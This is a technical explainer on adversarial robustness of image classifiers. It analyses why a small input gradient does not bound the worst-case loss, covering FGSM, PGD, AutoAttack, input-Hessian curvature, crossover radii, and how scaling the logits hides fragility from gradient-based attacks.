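# Curvature and higher-order terms: why a small input gradient does not guarantee a small worst-case loss

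## The worst-case loss and its first-order approximation

An adversarial perturbation is a small, deliberate change to an input that makes a machine-learning model give a wrong answer. For example, an attacker changes each pixel of an image by an amount too slight to notice, and a network that classified the original correctly now assigns the image to another class, often with high confidence. Training a network means reducing its loss, usually the cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct class. The worst-case loss at an image is the highest value the loss takes when an attacker may change the image by up to a fixed amount, and it measures how vulnerable the network is to adversarial perturbations.

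Nobody can compute that maximum exactly for large networks, so researchers often replace it with an estimate based on the input gradient, a vector that gives the slope of the loss with respect to each pixel. If the loss were linear in the input, a small input gradient would guarantee a small increase in the loss. That guarantee fails for real networks because their loss is curved and the estimate ignores the curvature.

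### Attacks and adversarial training

A norm measures the size of the attacker's change to the input, and a radius ε sets the largest size allowed. The max norm (ℓ∞) is the largest change to any single pixel, while the Euclidean norm (ℓ2) is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all pixels. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) motivated the max norm in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* by noting that an 8-bit image discards everything finer than 1/255 of the pixel range, so a classifier should not react to changes smaller than that.

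Radii in current use are larger. In *RobustBench*, a public leaderboard for robust classifiers, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues set the radius at 8/255 for CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes) and 4/255 for ImageNet (larger photographs in a thousand classes). They reasoned that the true label should survive any change of that size. It usually does, but there are exceptions. For *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) showed people the attacked CIFAR-10 images that had fooled their best network. They estimated that human accuracy would also level off near 90%, because some perturbations within the limit produce images that no longer match their labels.

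Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the training problem as a minimum over a maximum:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big]$$

Here x is an image, y its correct label, θ the network's weights and δ the perturbation. The inner maximisation is the attacker's problem, and its value is the worst-case loss. The outer minimisation is ordinary training applied to that value. Adversarial training alternates between the two, running an attack on each image in a batch and then updating the weights on the attacked images. Danskin's theorem justifies this update when the loss is smooth and the attack finds a true maximum, but neither condition holds for the networks in question. Mądry and colleagues relied instead on their observation that the loss on attacked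 images fell steadily during training.

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, is an attack of one step. It computes the input gradient by backpropagation, keeps only the sign of each component, and moves every pixel by the full radius in the direction of its sign:

$$x' = x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L)$$

This attack made one network misclassify 89.4% of the perturbed test images from MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, with pixel values from 0 to 1 and a radius of 0.25.

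Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps, usually starting from a random point inside the allowed region. At each step, it computes the gradient at the current point and moves each pixel a short distance in the direction of the gradient's sign. It then moves any pixel that is more than ε from its original value back to that limit, and any pixel outside the legal range to the nearest end of that range. Because PGD recomputes the gradient at every step, it can follow a curved loss. It increases the loss by performing descent on the loss's negative. According to *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), PGD remains the most common way to estimate the worst-case loss.

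Mądry and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network against PGD at radius 8/255, using seven steps of 2/255. The network classified 87.3% of clean test images correctly, 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under twenty. So for at least a tenth of the test images, a successful perturbation exists that one full step along the gradient's sign does not find. They also restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around individual images and found that the final losses were tightly clustered. This suggests that PGD comes close to the best a gradient-based attack can do, although they acknowledged that it does not rule out isolated peaks with higher loss.

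### The linear part and what it leaves out

Write g for the input gradient at the original image. The loss at a perturbed image splits exactly into its old value, a linear term and a remainder R that holds whatever the first two miss:

$$L(x+\delta) = L(x) + g\cdot\delta + R(\delta)$$

The linear term is easy to maximise. Under the max norm each pixel contributes its slope times its change, and the attacker does best by moving every pixel the full distance ε in whichever direction raises the loss. This is the FGSM step, and it adds ε times the sum of the absolute values of the slopes. Under the Euclidean norm the best step points along the gradient itself and adds ε times the gradient's Euclidean length. In general the increase is ε times what mathematicians call the dual norm of the gradient, here marked with a star:

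$$\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} L(x+\delta) \;\approx\; L(x) + \varepsilon\,\|g\|_*$$

Invisible changes to an image can raise the loss sharply because their effects add up over all the pixels. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values. Suppose the loss has a slope of 0.01 in each of them, on a pixel scale from 0 to 1. At radius 8/255, the linear term then reaches about 0.96, which is a large increase for a cross-entropy loss. If changes of the same size had random signs, their effects would mostly cancel, typically shifting the loss by less than 0.02.

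The formula also suggests replacing the attack during training with a penalty on the gradient's norm. Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2019) proved in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* that, for small enough ε, training on an equal mixture of clean and attacked images has the same effect, to first order, as adding this penalty to the loss with weight ε/2. If FGSM supplies the attacked images, the penalty is the sum of the absolute slopes. Drucker and LeCun proposed the Euclidean version in 1991 to improve generalisation. They called it double backpropagation because training has to differentiate the gradient.

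The approximation above drops the remainder R, which can be large even for logistic regression, a linear model with a curved loss. Goodfellow and colleagues pointed out that FGSM finds the most damaging perturbation for this model, but the first-order formula can still underestimate the damage. If the model classifies an image correctly by a margin of 4 and an attack can lower the margin by 6, the loss, log(1 + e^(−margin)), rises from 0.02 to 2.13, while the formula predicts 0.13. The gradient at the clean image is small only because the loss flattens out where the model is confident.

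For a smooth loss the leading part of the remainder is quadratic:

$$R(\delta) \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\top} H\,\delta$$

H is the input Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to pairs of pixel values. For CIFAR-10 it is a 3,072 × 3,072 matrix. Its eigenvalues are the curvatures of the loss along a set of perpendicular directions. Zero curvature means the slope stays constant along that direction, to second order, and a large positive curvature means the slope steepens as the attacker moves uphill. The gradient term grows in proportion to the distance moved and the quadratic term grows with the square of that distance, so their relative size depends on the radius.

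Much of the literature on training neural networks uses "curvature" to mean the second derivatives of the loss with respect to the weights, not the inputs. Those derivatives describe how the loss curves as training changes the weights while the image stays fixed. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018) stress in *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa* that their Hessian is taken with respect to the inputs. *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization* (2026) links the two curvatures in a proposition, and argues from it that the ordinary dynamics of gradient descent, which limit the weight curvature, indirectly limit the input curvature too.

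### Two questions about gradients

Large input gradients may explain why ordinary networks are vulnerable, but that would not show that training a network to have small gradients makes it robust. People often treat evidence about the first claim as evidence about the second.

Goodfellow and colleagues answered yes to the first question. Earlier writers had blamed the extreme nonlinearity of deep networks, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that a linear function with enough inputs is already vulnerable, because many small slopes add up, as in the CIFAR-10 example above. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues supplied stronger evidence. They trained CIFAR-10 networks by several methods and at many penalty strengths, and found that vulnerability to PGD tracked the average gradient norm almost perfectly, whatever the method. They also proved that at initialisation the summed slopes of common architectures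 grow with the square root of the number of inputs. However, their CIFAR-10 comparison used a radius of 0.5% of the pixel range, or about 1.3/255, which is roughly a sixth of the usual benchmark radius of 8/255. They warn that higher-order terms may dominate for perturbations of finite size. Their experiments show that this did not happen at 1.3/255, but do not settle whether it happens at 8/255.

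Other evidence counts against the linear approximation. Many networks are piecewise linear functions of their input, and *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tests whether an image and its FGSM counterpart lie on the same linear piece. They do not, and the line between them crosses more pieces than a line in a random direction. The paper concludes that this falsifies the linear explanation. It does refute the strict version, but a function can pass through many pieces and still increase at a nearly steady rate, so the number of pieces does not determine the size of R. Stronger evidence comes from Mądry and colleagues, who observed that some of the perturbations PGD found pointed against the gradient at the original image. If the loss were linear, such perturbations would lower it.

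Even if the gradient at an image is small, the loss can still be high elsewhere within the allowed radius. The first-order formula therefore gives a guarantee only together with a bound on the remainder R. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues caution that small gradients can create a false sense of robustness, since they may hinder attacks that depend on gradients (gradient masking) and leave the network as easy to fool as before. A small gradient at every point of the allowed region would suffice, because the loss could then rise by at most ε times the largest dual norm of the gradient in that region, but a gradient penalty computed at the training images controls the gradient at only one point in each region.

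The distinction also explains how two seemingly contradictory claims can both be right. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that networks are vulnerable to attack because they are too linear, while Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that adversarial training makes the loss more linear and argued that this makes networks robust. These claims are compatible because a linear loss is vulnerable only when it is steep.

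### Estimating robust accuracy

Experiments on these questions mostly report robust accuracy, the share of test images that a network classifies correctly under every perturbation within the radius. Croce and colleagues note that computing it exactly is NP-hard even for networks with a single layer. In practice an evaluator runs an attack and counts the images that survive. A perturbation that succeeds proves an image vulnerable, whereas a failed search proves nothing, so the count is an upper bound on robust accuracy. (The loss that the attack reaches is, for the same reason, a lower bound on the worst-case loss.)

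Certified methods give lower bounds on robust accuracy. *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (2025), for example, builds networks from layers that cannot increase the distance between two inputs. If the correct class's score leads the others by a large enough margin, no perturbation within the radius can change the prediction. These lower bounds are often far too pessimistic, especially for networks trained without the certificate, so the leaderboard of Croce and colleagues reports only upper bounds.

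An upper bound on robust accuracy can be very loose. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) re-examines one CIFAR-10 defence with a reported robust accuracy of 48.4% at radius 0.01, using stronger attacks on the same network at the same radius. Tripling PGD's step size cut the figure to 26%. Fifty iterations brought it to 20%, 250 iterations to 10%, and three repetitions of the longer attack to 7%. A different attack, which starts from a misclassified image far away and works back towards the original, lowered it to 5%, and to 0% after a few repeats.

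Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, built AutoAttack to take such settings out of the evaluator's hands. It runs four attacks in sequence, each on the images that the earlier ones failed to fool:

- PGD on the cross-entropy loss with an automatic step size. The first steps have length 2ε, and at set checkpoints the attack halves the step and returns to the best point so far if progress has stalled.
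- The same procedure on another loss, a ratio of differences between the network's raw class scores. Cross-entropy gradients can vanish when a network is very confident, and this ratio does not change if someone multiplies all the scores by a constant.
- FAB, which looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the predicted class.
- Square Attack, a random search that needs no gradients, with 5,000 queries to the network.

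An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it. The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues had accuracies of 44.75%, 44.28%, 44.75% and 53.10% against the individual attacks. Its accuracy against all four combined was 44.04%, because the attacks succeeded on slightly different images. The earlier published figure was 47.04%.

AutoAttack is still the standard evaluation, and robust accuracy measured with it has improved considerably. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, lists 98 robust CIFAR-10 networks at radius 8/255 with a mean robust accuracy of 53.44%. The best reaches 75.28%, with 93.6% accuracy on clean images. These figures are also upper bounds. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) reports that an attack tailored to one defence cut that defence's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from a claimed 72% to 11%, although the original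 evaluation had included AutoAttack.

Robust accuracy at a single radius also does not show how networks compare at other radii. In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) search for the smallest perturbation that fools the network on each image, then use the sizes of these perturbations to plot robust accuracy against radius. The curves of different networks fall at different rates and can cross. Under the Euclidean norm, moving away from the benchmark radius shifted 17 CIFAR-10 defences by at least five places in the ranking.

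## When the second-order term outweighs the gradient term

How much the neglected curvature matters depends on how steep the loss is at the image, how strongly it curves there and how far the attacker may go. The simplest way to compare these quantities is to suppose that the loss near the image is exactly quadratic, so that the remainder R consists of the Hessian term alone:

$$L(x+\delta) = L(x) + g\cdot\delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\top}H\,\delta$$

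Let ν be the largest eigenvalue of H and u a corresponding unit eigenvector. The loss curves upward most strongly along u. Assume for now that ν is positive. The algebra is easiest under the Euclidean norm, so |g| is the Euclidean length of the gradient.

### The crossover radius

Suppose that the gradient points along u. A step of length ε in that direction raises the loss by

$$\varepsilon|g| + \tfrac{1}{2}\nu\varepsilon^2$$

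This step raises the loss at least as much as any other step of the same length, because it maximises both the gradient term and the second-order term. The two terms are equal at the crossover radius, ε = 2|g|/ν, where the first-order formula predicts half of the true increase. It predicts 91% of the increase at a tenth of that radius and only 9% at ten times that radius.

If the gradient is not parallel to u, no single step maximises both terms. The attacker can still gain the full ½νε² by moving along u or −u, whichever is uphill. The largest possible increase therefore lies between ε|g·u| + ½νε² and ε|g| + ½νε².

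The crossover radius depends only on the ratio of curvature to gradient. Srinivas, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Training of Low-Curvature Neural Networks*, call this ratio the normalised curvature. They define it as the largest absolute eigenvalue of the Hessian divided by the sum of the gradient's length and a small constant that prevents division by zero. They use a ratio because multiplying a loss by ten makes its gradient and Hessian ten times larger without making the loss any less linear. A robust network with small gradients will tend to have a small Hessian too, and only the ratio shows whether it is closer to linear. If the eigenvalue used in the ratio is positive, the crossover radius is 2 divided by the normalised curvature. An ordinary network in their experiments had an average normalised curvature of 271, which corresponds to a crossover radius of about 0.007,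 well below the 0.05 radius of the weakest attack they tried.

If a gradient penalty makes |g| ten times smaller and leaves ν unchanged, the crossover radius also becomes ten times smaller. The first-order term then describes the loss only over this shorter distance.

### The shortest perturbation that fools the model

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues turned the problem round. Instead of fixing the radius and asking how far the loss can rise, they fixed the rise that the attacker needs and looked for the shortest perturbation that produces it. They took a classifier with two classes and the log loss. The classifier is right as long as it gives the correct class a probability of at least one half, which means a loss of at most log 2. Let c be the loss margin, the amount by which the loss at the image falls short of this threshold, and let r* be the shortest perturbation that raises the quadratic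 loss by c. In rearranged form, their Theorem 1 gives these lower and upper bounds on its length:

$$\frac{2c}{|g|+\sqrt{|g|^2+2\nu c}} \;\le\; |r^*| \;\le\; \frac{2c}{|g\cdot u|+\sqrt{(g\cdot u)^2+2\nu c}}$$

The proof is short. For the lower bound, write ρ for the length of r*. The gradient term at r* is at most |g|ρ, by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, and the Hessian term is at most ½νρ², because the loss curves upward by no more than ν in any direction. Together they must reach c, so

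$$|g|\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}\nu\rho^2 \ge c$$

The left side grows with ρ, so ρ is at least the positive solution of the corresponding equation. Rearranging this solution gives the lower bound.

To prove the upper bound, we only need to find one fooling perturbation. We choose the sign of u so that g·u is not negative. Moving a distance α along u then raises the loss by α(g·u) + ½να², which reaches c when α equals the right-hand side of the theorem. The shortest fooling perturbation cannot be longer than this one.

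Both bounds fall as the curvature rises, and they also fall as the gradient grows.

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues plot the bounds for |g| = 1, c = 1 and g·u = 0.5. A margin of 1 is slightly more than the log loss allows with two classes, but this does not affect the comparison. The table gives the lower and upper bounds for these values at several curvatures, then for a gradient one tenth as long in the same direction, and then for no gradient.

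| Curvature ν | Gradient length 1 | Gradient length 0.1 | Zero gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 2 | 10 to 20 | no limit |
| 1 | 0.732 to 1.000 | 1.318 to 1.365 | 1.414 |
| 10 | 0.358 to 0.400 | 0.437 to 0.442 | 0.447 |
| 100 | 0.132 to 0.137 | 0.140 to 0.141 | 0.141 |

Without curvature, a gradient ten times smaller makes the fooling radius ten times larger, as the first-order formula predicts. At curvature 100, the same reduction lengthens the radius by at most 7%, because most of the loss increase now occurs beyond the crossover radius, which is 0.02 for a gradient of length 1. In general, when the gradient points along u, the attacker has to go beyond the crossover radius if νc is greater than 4|g|².

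The direction of the gradient matters little when the curvature is large. The two bounds differ by a factor of two at zero curvature but by less than 4% at curvature 100. They coincide when g and u are parallel. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues measured how close to parallel g and u are in real networks. On CIFAR-10, the ratio of |g·u| to |g| averaged 0.43 for an ordinary network and 0.90 after they fine-tuned it on adversarial examples, compared with roughly 0.02 for two random directions.

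### Taking the gradient to zero

Suppose that training removes the gradient at the image completely and leaves the curvature as it was. Both bounds then become

$$|r^*| = \sqrt{\frac{2c}{\nu}}$$

The fooling radius approaches this finite value as the gradient shrinks. Under the quadratic model, a gradient penalty alone cannot raise the radius above this limit, which the curvature sets. To double the limit, training would have to cut the curvature to a quarter of its value.

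The loss margin cannot make up for high curvature either. The log loss is never negative, so with two classes the margin c is at most log 2, or about 0.69, however confident the network is. A network that is robust at a Euclidean radius of 0.5 must therefore have a curvature below about 5.5, whatever its gradient.

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues also give simplified bounds, which do not show this limit. The simplified upper bound, c/|g·u|, has no curvature term and goes to infinity as the gradient vanishes. The simplified lower bound, c/|g| − 2νc²/|g|³, becomes negative once 2νc exceeds |g|². Both bounds are correct, but they are useful only when the curvature is small enough for the first-order formula to be roughly right anyway.

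A gradient penalty might still be sufficient if reducing the gradient always reduced the curvature too. Lyu, Huang and Liang (2015) relied on an approximation with this property in one of the first papers on such penalties, *A Unified Gradient Regularization Family for Adversarial Examples*. They derived the gradient penalty from the first-order worst case for a whole family of norms, then replaced the Hessian in the second-order term with gg^⊤, the outer product of the gradient with itself. They concluded that the resulting term, ½ε²|g|², mostly duplicates the first-order one. If the approximation were accurate, the curvature would vanish along with the gradient and the zero-gradient limit would not matter.

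However, the approximation leaves out curvature in the network's output probabilities, and it fails even for logistic regression. When a logistic regression model classifies an image correctly by a margin of 4, the true curvature is more than 50 times |g|².

In a network with hidden layers, the input gradient can be zero at a point where the curvature is large. *Low Curvature Activations Reduce Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) derives the input Hessian of a two-layer network and shows that it depends on the second derivative of the activation function, whereas the gradient depends on the first. Consider two hidden units with the softplus activation log(1 + e^a), a smooth version of ReLU. One unit receives kz and the other −kz, where z is the distance moved along some direction in pixel space, and the network adds their outputs. At z = 0 the slopes are k/2 and −k/2, so the gradient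 along this direction is zero. The second derivatives are both k²/4, so the curvature is k²/2, or 200 when k = 20.

Trained networks seem to fall between these extremes. The gradient penalty that Srinivas and colleagues tested also lowered the curvature, but much of it remained.

Srinivas and colleagues argue that small gradients are not sufficient for robustness and that low curvature is necessary. But the inequality they prove in support of this gives a sufficient condition. It limits the change in the loss to roughly ε|g|(1 + εC), where C is the normalised curvature, so a network with a small gradient and a small C is robust. The claim that low curvature is necessary comes from the upper bound in Theorem 1, which holds only within the quadratic model.

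The inequality assumes a limit on C that holds at every point, but C grows without bound if the gradient goes to zero while the curvature stays fixed. The pair of softplus units violates this assumption at z = 0. With a zero gradient, the inequality would rule out any change in the loss, but it doesn't apply there, so the two results don't conflict in this case either.

### Negative curvature

The loss bends downward along eigenvectors of the Hessian that have negative eigenvalues. If the gradient points along an eigenvector with eigenvalue −κ, a step of length ε in that direction raises the loss by ε|g| − ½κε², which is less than the first-order formula predicts. The loss along this line peaks at a distance of |g|/κ, after a rise of |g|²/(2κ), so an attacker who needs a larger rise has to look in another direction. If no eigenvalue is positive, there is no better direction. The first-order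 formula is then an upper bound on the worst-case loss, so a small gradient does guarantee a small increase.

*Asymmetric Certified Robustness via Feature-Convex Neural Networks* (Pfrommer, Anderson and colleagues, 2023) uses this principle to build classifiers that compute a convex score for one sensitive class, such as malware, and label a file as malware if the score is positive. A convex function never drops below its tangent plane, so the gradient at the file limits how fast an attacker can lower the score. In the simplest version of the network, the score divided by the dual norm of its gradient is a certified radius, which can be computed without second derivatives. The guarantee protects only the sensitive class, because making a harmless file look like malware means raising the score, and curvature helps an attacker do that.

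For an ordinary loss, downward curvature can help the defender only locally. A function that curves downward everywhere and is bounded below must be constant. Cross-entropy is never negative, so unless it is constant, it must curve upward somewhere. One upward-curving direction at the image is enough for the upper bound in Theorem 1, however many of the other eigenvalues are negative. An attack that follows gradients may also stop at a nearby peak when the loss is higher elsewhere within the radius, which makes the network look more robust than it is.

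Normalised curvature uses the absolute value of the eigenvalue, so it does not distinguish positive from negative curvature. A network whose strongest curvature is negative can therefore score badly even though that curvature hinders the attacker.

### Limits on each pixel

Under the max norm, the allowed region is a cube instead of a ball. The linear term is still easy to maximise, one pixel at a time, but adding the quadratic term makes the problem much harder.

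When the perturbation is confined to a ball, one can describe it by its components along the eigenvectors of H. This rotation leaves the ball unchanged and removes all interaction between the components except the shared limit on their total length. According to *A Linear-Time Algorithm for Trust Region Problems* (2014), finding an approximate maximum takes about as long as approximating the top eigenvalue, even if the loss curves upward in some directions and downward in others.

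A rotated cube is a different region, so the same trick does not work. When the loss curves upward in every direction, the maximum lies at a corner of the cube, where every pixel has moved by exactly +ε or −ε. The best sign for one pixel depends on the signs of the others, and a CIFAR-10 image has 2^3072 combinations of signs. *SOAR* (Ma, Faghri and colleagues, 2020), which derives a training penalty from the second-order expansion, points out that this is Boolean quadratic programming, which is NP-hard. Lyu and colleagues had already encountered a version of the problem in linear regression, where finding the worst perturbation exactly means maximising a convex function.

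For a quadratic form that curves upward everywhere, the maximum can be approximated with a semidefinite relaxation, an easier problem in which a matrix replaces the list of signs. Yurii Nesterov proved that this relaxation overestimates the maximum by a factor of at most π/2, or about 1.57. *Improving the constant in Nesterov's π/2-theorem* (2021) lowers the factor to 1.23 when the relaxed solution has rank two. But Ma and colleagues rejected this approach for training because it needs the exact Hessian, which has 9.4 million entries for a CIFAR-10 image, and because solving the relaxation for every image in every batch would take too long.

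They enclosed the cube in a ball instead. If an image has d pixel values, the corners of the cube lie at a Euclidean distance of √d·ε from its centre, so the smallest ball that contains the cube has that radius. For CIFAR-10, √d is about 55, and a per-pixel radius of 8/255 turns into a Euclidean radius of 1.74. Maximising the two terms separately over this ball gives an upper bound on the increase under the quadratic model:

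$$\sqrt{d}\,\varepsilon\,|g| + \tfrac{1}{2}\,d\,\varepsilon^2\,\nu$$

The first term is usually close to the exact linear increase, which is ε times the sum of the absolute slopes. If the slopes look like draws from a normal distribution centred on zero, the first term is about 25% too large. The second term can be much too large, depending on how the curved direction u is spread over the pixels. If the loss curves only along u, the true maximum of the quadratic term over the cube is ½νε² times the square of the sum of the absolute entries of u. When all entries of u have the same size, this square is 3,072 and the second term is exact. When only one entry is non-zero, the square is 1 and the second term is 3,072 times too large.

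The same factor weakens Theorem 1. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues remark that their Euclidean result also limits the size of per-pixel perturbations, because each norm bounds the other up to a constant. With zero gradient, a margin of 1 and curvature 100, the Euclidean fooling radius is 0.141. If we convert this radius without knowing u, we learn only that the per-pixel fooling radius lies between 0.65/255 and 36/255. The benchmark radius of 8/255 is well inside that range, so we cannot determine from the conversion whether the network is robust at that radius.

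Ma and colleagues worried that the cube fills a vanishing share of the ball's volume as the dimension grows. Comparing volumes exaggerates the problem, because an attack looks for the highest loss in a region and the corners of the cube reach the surface of the ball. They ran PGD in both regions while training with their penalty. At the start, the loss reached 76.0 in the cube and 112.1 in the ball, and at the end it reached 7.0 and 20.2. The ratio between the two roughly doubled, from about 1.5 to 2.9, but stayed far below the worst case of 3,072. These figures come from attacks, so they may understate both maxima.

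Higher dimension also lowers the per-pixel radius at which the curvature term overtakes the gradient term. If the gradient and the curvature both point along a direction that spreads evenly over the pixels, the two terms are equal at a per-pixel radius of 2|g|/(ν√d), which for CIFAR-10 is 55 times smaller than the Euclidean crossover radius. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that many small slopes add up across pixels. Curvature adds up faster, because at a fixed per-pixel radius the curvature term grows in proportion to the number of pixels, while the gradient term grows with its square root.

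### From the quadratic model to real networks

Theorem 1 refutes the idea that a small gradient at an image guarantees a small worst-case loss, because one counterexample is enough. It does not show that any particular network with small gradients is fragile, or that low curvature at an image makes a network robust there. The perturbation r* is adversarial for the quadratic model, and a real loss may follow that model for only part of the perturbation's length.

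The lower bound has rigorous counterparts for smooth networks, but they need a limit on the curvature throughout a region. They apply to the score margin, the correct class's score minus a rival's, which an attacker must bring down to zero. Mustafa, Vandermeulen and Kloft (2020), in *Input Hessian Regularization of Neural Networks*, proved that every fooling perturbation δ satisfies

$$|\delta| \;\ge\; \max_{R>0}\,\min\left\{R,\; \frac{s}{|\nabla s| + \tfrac{1}{2}R\,K_R}\right\}$$

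Here s is the score margin at the image, ∇s is its gradient there, and K_R is the largest norm of its Hessian within distance R. If K_R equals a constant K for every R, the best choice of R solves |∇s|R + ½KR² = s. The lower bound in Theorem 1 comes from the same equation, with the loss margin instead of the score margin. *Compositional Curvature Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (Entesari, Sharifi and Fazlyab, 2024) derives the same square-root formula. Its curvature constant limits how fast the gradient can change between the image and any other point, and the paper computes a bound on this constant layer by layer.

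Such guarantees are more useful when the curvature bounds are tighter. Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Second-Order Provable Defenses against Adversarial Attacks*, search for the nearest point on the decision boundary by minimising the squared distance from the image plus a multiple of the score margin. The squared distance curves upward in every direction, so if the multiple is small enough given the bounds on the network's curvature, the sum is convex and its minimum is easy to find. If that minimum lies on the decision boundary, it is provably the nearest adversarial example. This happened for 44%, 23% and 20% of images on MNIST networks with two, three and four layers respectively. When the bounds are much larger than the true curvature, the certified radius shrinks towards zero. The method does not cover ReLU networks directly, because ReLU has no derivative at zero.

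The zero-gradient limit comes from the upper bound in Theorem 1, which is harder to carry over. Entesari and colleagues derive an attack certificate, a radius within which a fooling perturbation must exist, but it is available only if |∇s|² is at least 2Ks, where K is now their curvature constant. An image with a positive margin and zero gradient never meets this condition. K only bounds the curvature from above, and a flat function satisfies that bound too. Proving that an attack succeeds where the gradient is zero would require a lower bound on the curvature. If the second derivative of the loss along u stayed above some positive value μ for the whole distance ε, the loss would rise by at least ½με². Measuring the Hessian at the image does not show that the second derivative stays above μ over that distance.

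The same gap appears when Mustafa and colleagues turn their theorem into a training method. Finding the largest Hessian norm in a region takes too much computation, so they use the Hessian at the image and assume that the network is locally close to quadratic.

That assumption can fail badly even for simple models. In the earlier logistic regression example, the first-order formula predicts a loss of 0.13 and the second-order formula predicts 0.44, but the true loss is 2.13. The second-order estimate is better but still misses most of the increase in loss, because when a model is confident at an image, both the slope and the second derivative there are small.

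Deep networks can behave similarly. *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* (2024) compares a gradient-penalised network with an adversarially trained one. The two had similar gradients and normalised curvatures at the original image, but a short way along the attack, the gradient-penalised network's curvature rose sharply and its loss also rose.

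## Why derivatives at the data point can miss the whole danger

In the logistic regression example with a margin of 4, adding the Hessian term recovered about a fifth of the true increase in the loss, and it recovers almost nothing when the model is more confident. Higher derivatives at the same point do not solve the problem, because a loss can be almost perfectly flat around an image and steep a short distance away.

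### Confidence flattens the loss

A network's raw class scores are called logits, and the softmax function converts them into probabilities. With two classes, the loss is again log(1 + e^(−m)), where the logit margin m is the correct class's logit minus the other logit.

Suppose the margin m is 10, so the model gives the correct class a probability of 99.995%, and an attack can lower the margin by 20. At the image, the loss is about 0.000045, and its first and second derivatives with respect to the margin have about the same magnitude. The first-order formula predicts an increase of 20 × 0.000045, or about 0.0009. The second-order term adds ½ × 20² × 0.000045, which brings the predicted increase to about 0.01. At the attacked margin of −10, the true loss is about 10, roughly a thousand times the second-order prediction.

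The third-order and fourth-order terms would add 0.06 and 0.30. Including all the remaining terms would not fix the estimate either, because the Taylor series around m = 10 converges only for changes in the margin smaller than about 10.5 and diverges for a change of 20.

Ma and colleagues analysed this failure for logistic regression with a weight vector w. If q is the probability of the correct class, the input gradient has length (1 − q)|w| and the input Hessian is q(1 − q)ww^⊤. Both contain the factor 1 − q, which goes to zero as the model becomes confident and correct. A training penalty built from these derivatives then no longer limits the size of w, even though that size determines how far an attack can move the margin.

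They add that a second-order expansion can still be exact if we take the Hessian at the right point between the image and the attacked image. In the example, one such point is 36% of the way to the attacked image. The margin there is 2.9, and the second derivative is 0.05, about 1,100 times its value at the original image. But finding this point requires knowing the loss between the two images.

### Scaling the logits

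A network can become more confident without becoming more robust. If a model's logit margin is 1 and falls by 1 per unit of distance, the decision boundary is at distance 1. Multiplying all the logits by ten leaves every prediction and the boundary unchanged, but it greatly changes most of the quantities from the previous section.

| Quantity | Original logits | Logits times ten |
|---|---|---|
| Loss at the image | 0.31 | 0.000045 |
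| Gradient length | 0.27 | 0.00045 |
| Curvature | 0.20 | 0.0045 |
| Normalised curvature | 0.73 | 10 |
| Distance to the boundary under the quadratic model | 1.03 | 17.4 |
| True distance to the boundary | 1 | 1 |
| Worst-case loss at radius 2 | 1.31 | 10 |

Scaling the logits reduces the gradient about 590-fold and the curvature 43-fold, but the worst-case loss at radius 2 rises. The quadratic model behind Theorem 1 was accurate to 3% for the original logits, but after scaling it overestimates the fooling distance by a factor of 17. Normalised curvature does reflect the change, because dividing the Hessian by the gradient cancels the factor 1 − q.

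A network can therefore easily lower a gradient penalty by becoming highly confident. Ordinary training already favours larger logits on correctly classified images because they lower the loss. Once the margin is large enough, they also lower the penalty, so the network can reduce both terms of the training objective at once.

Misclassified images limit this effect. At a margin of −1, multiplying the logits by ten raises the loss from 1.31 to 10 and the gradient from 0.73 to 10. If every training image had a margin of either 1 or −1, this scaling would lower the average gradient only if the model misclassified fewer than 2.8% of them, and the average loss only if it misclassified fewer than 3.5%. The scaling also raises the gradient at correctly classified images very close to the boundary, from 0.48 to 2.7 at a margin of 0.1. But a large network can often classify every training image correctly,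 and then a large enough scale shrinks the gradient at all of them.

The same thing happens with more than two classes. The cross-entropy gradient is a weighted sum of the logits' gradients, and all the weights vanish as the probability of the correct class approaches one. *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019) points out that, because computers have finite precision, the computed gradient becomes exactly zero once the logits are scaled up enough, and PGD then gets stuck. Croce and Hein found that the gradient of a published CIFAR-10 defence was zero for almost every pixel value, so 100 steps of PGD were ineffective. When they divided the logits by a constant, which did not change the network's predictions, the same attack gave a much more accurate estimate of robustness.

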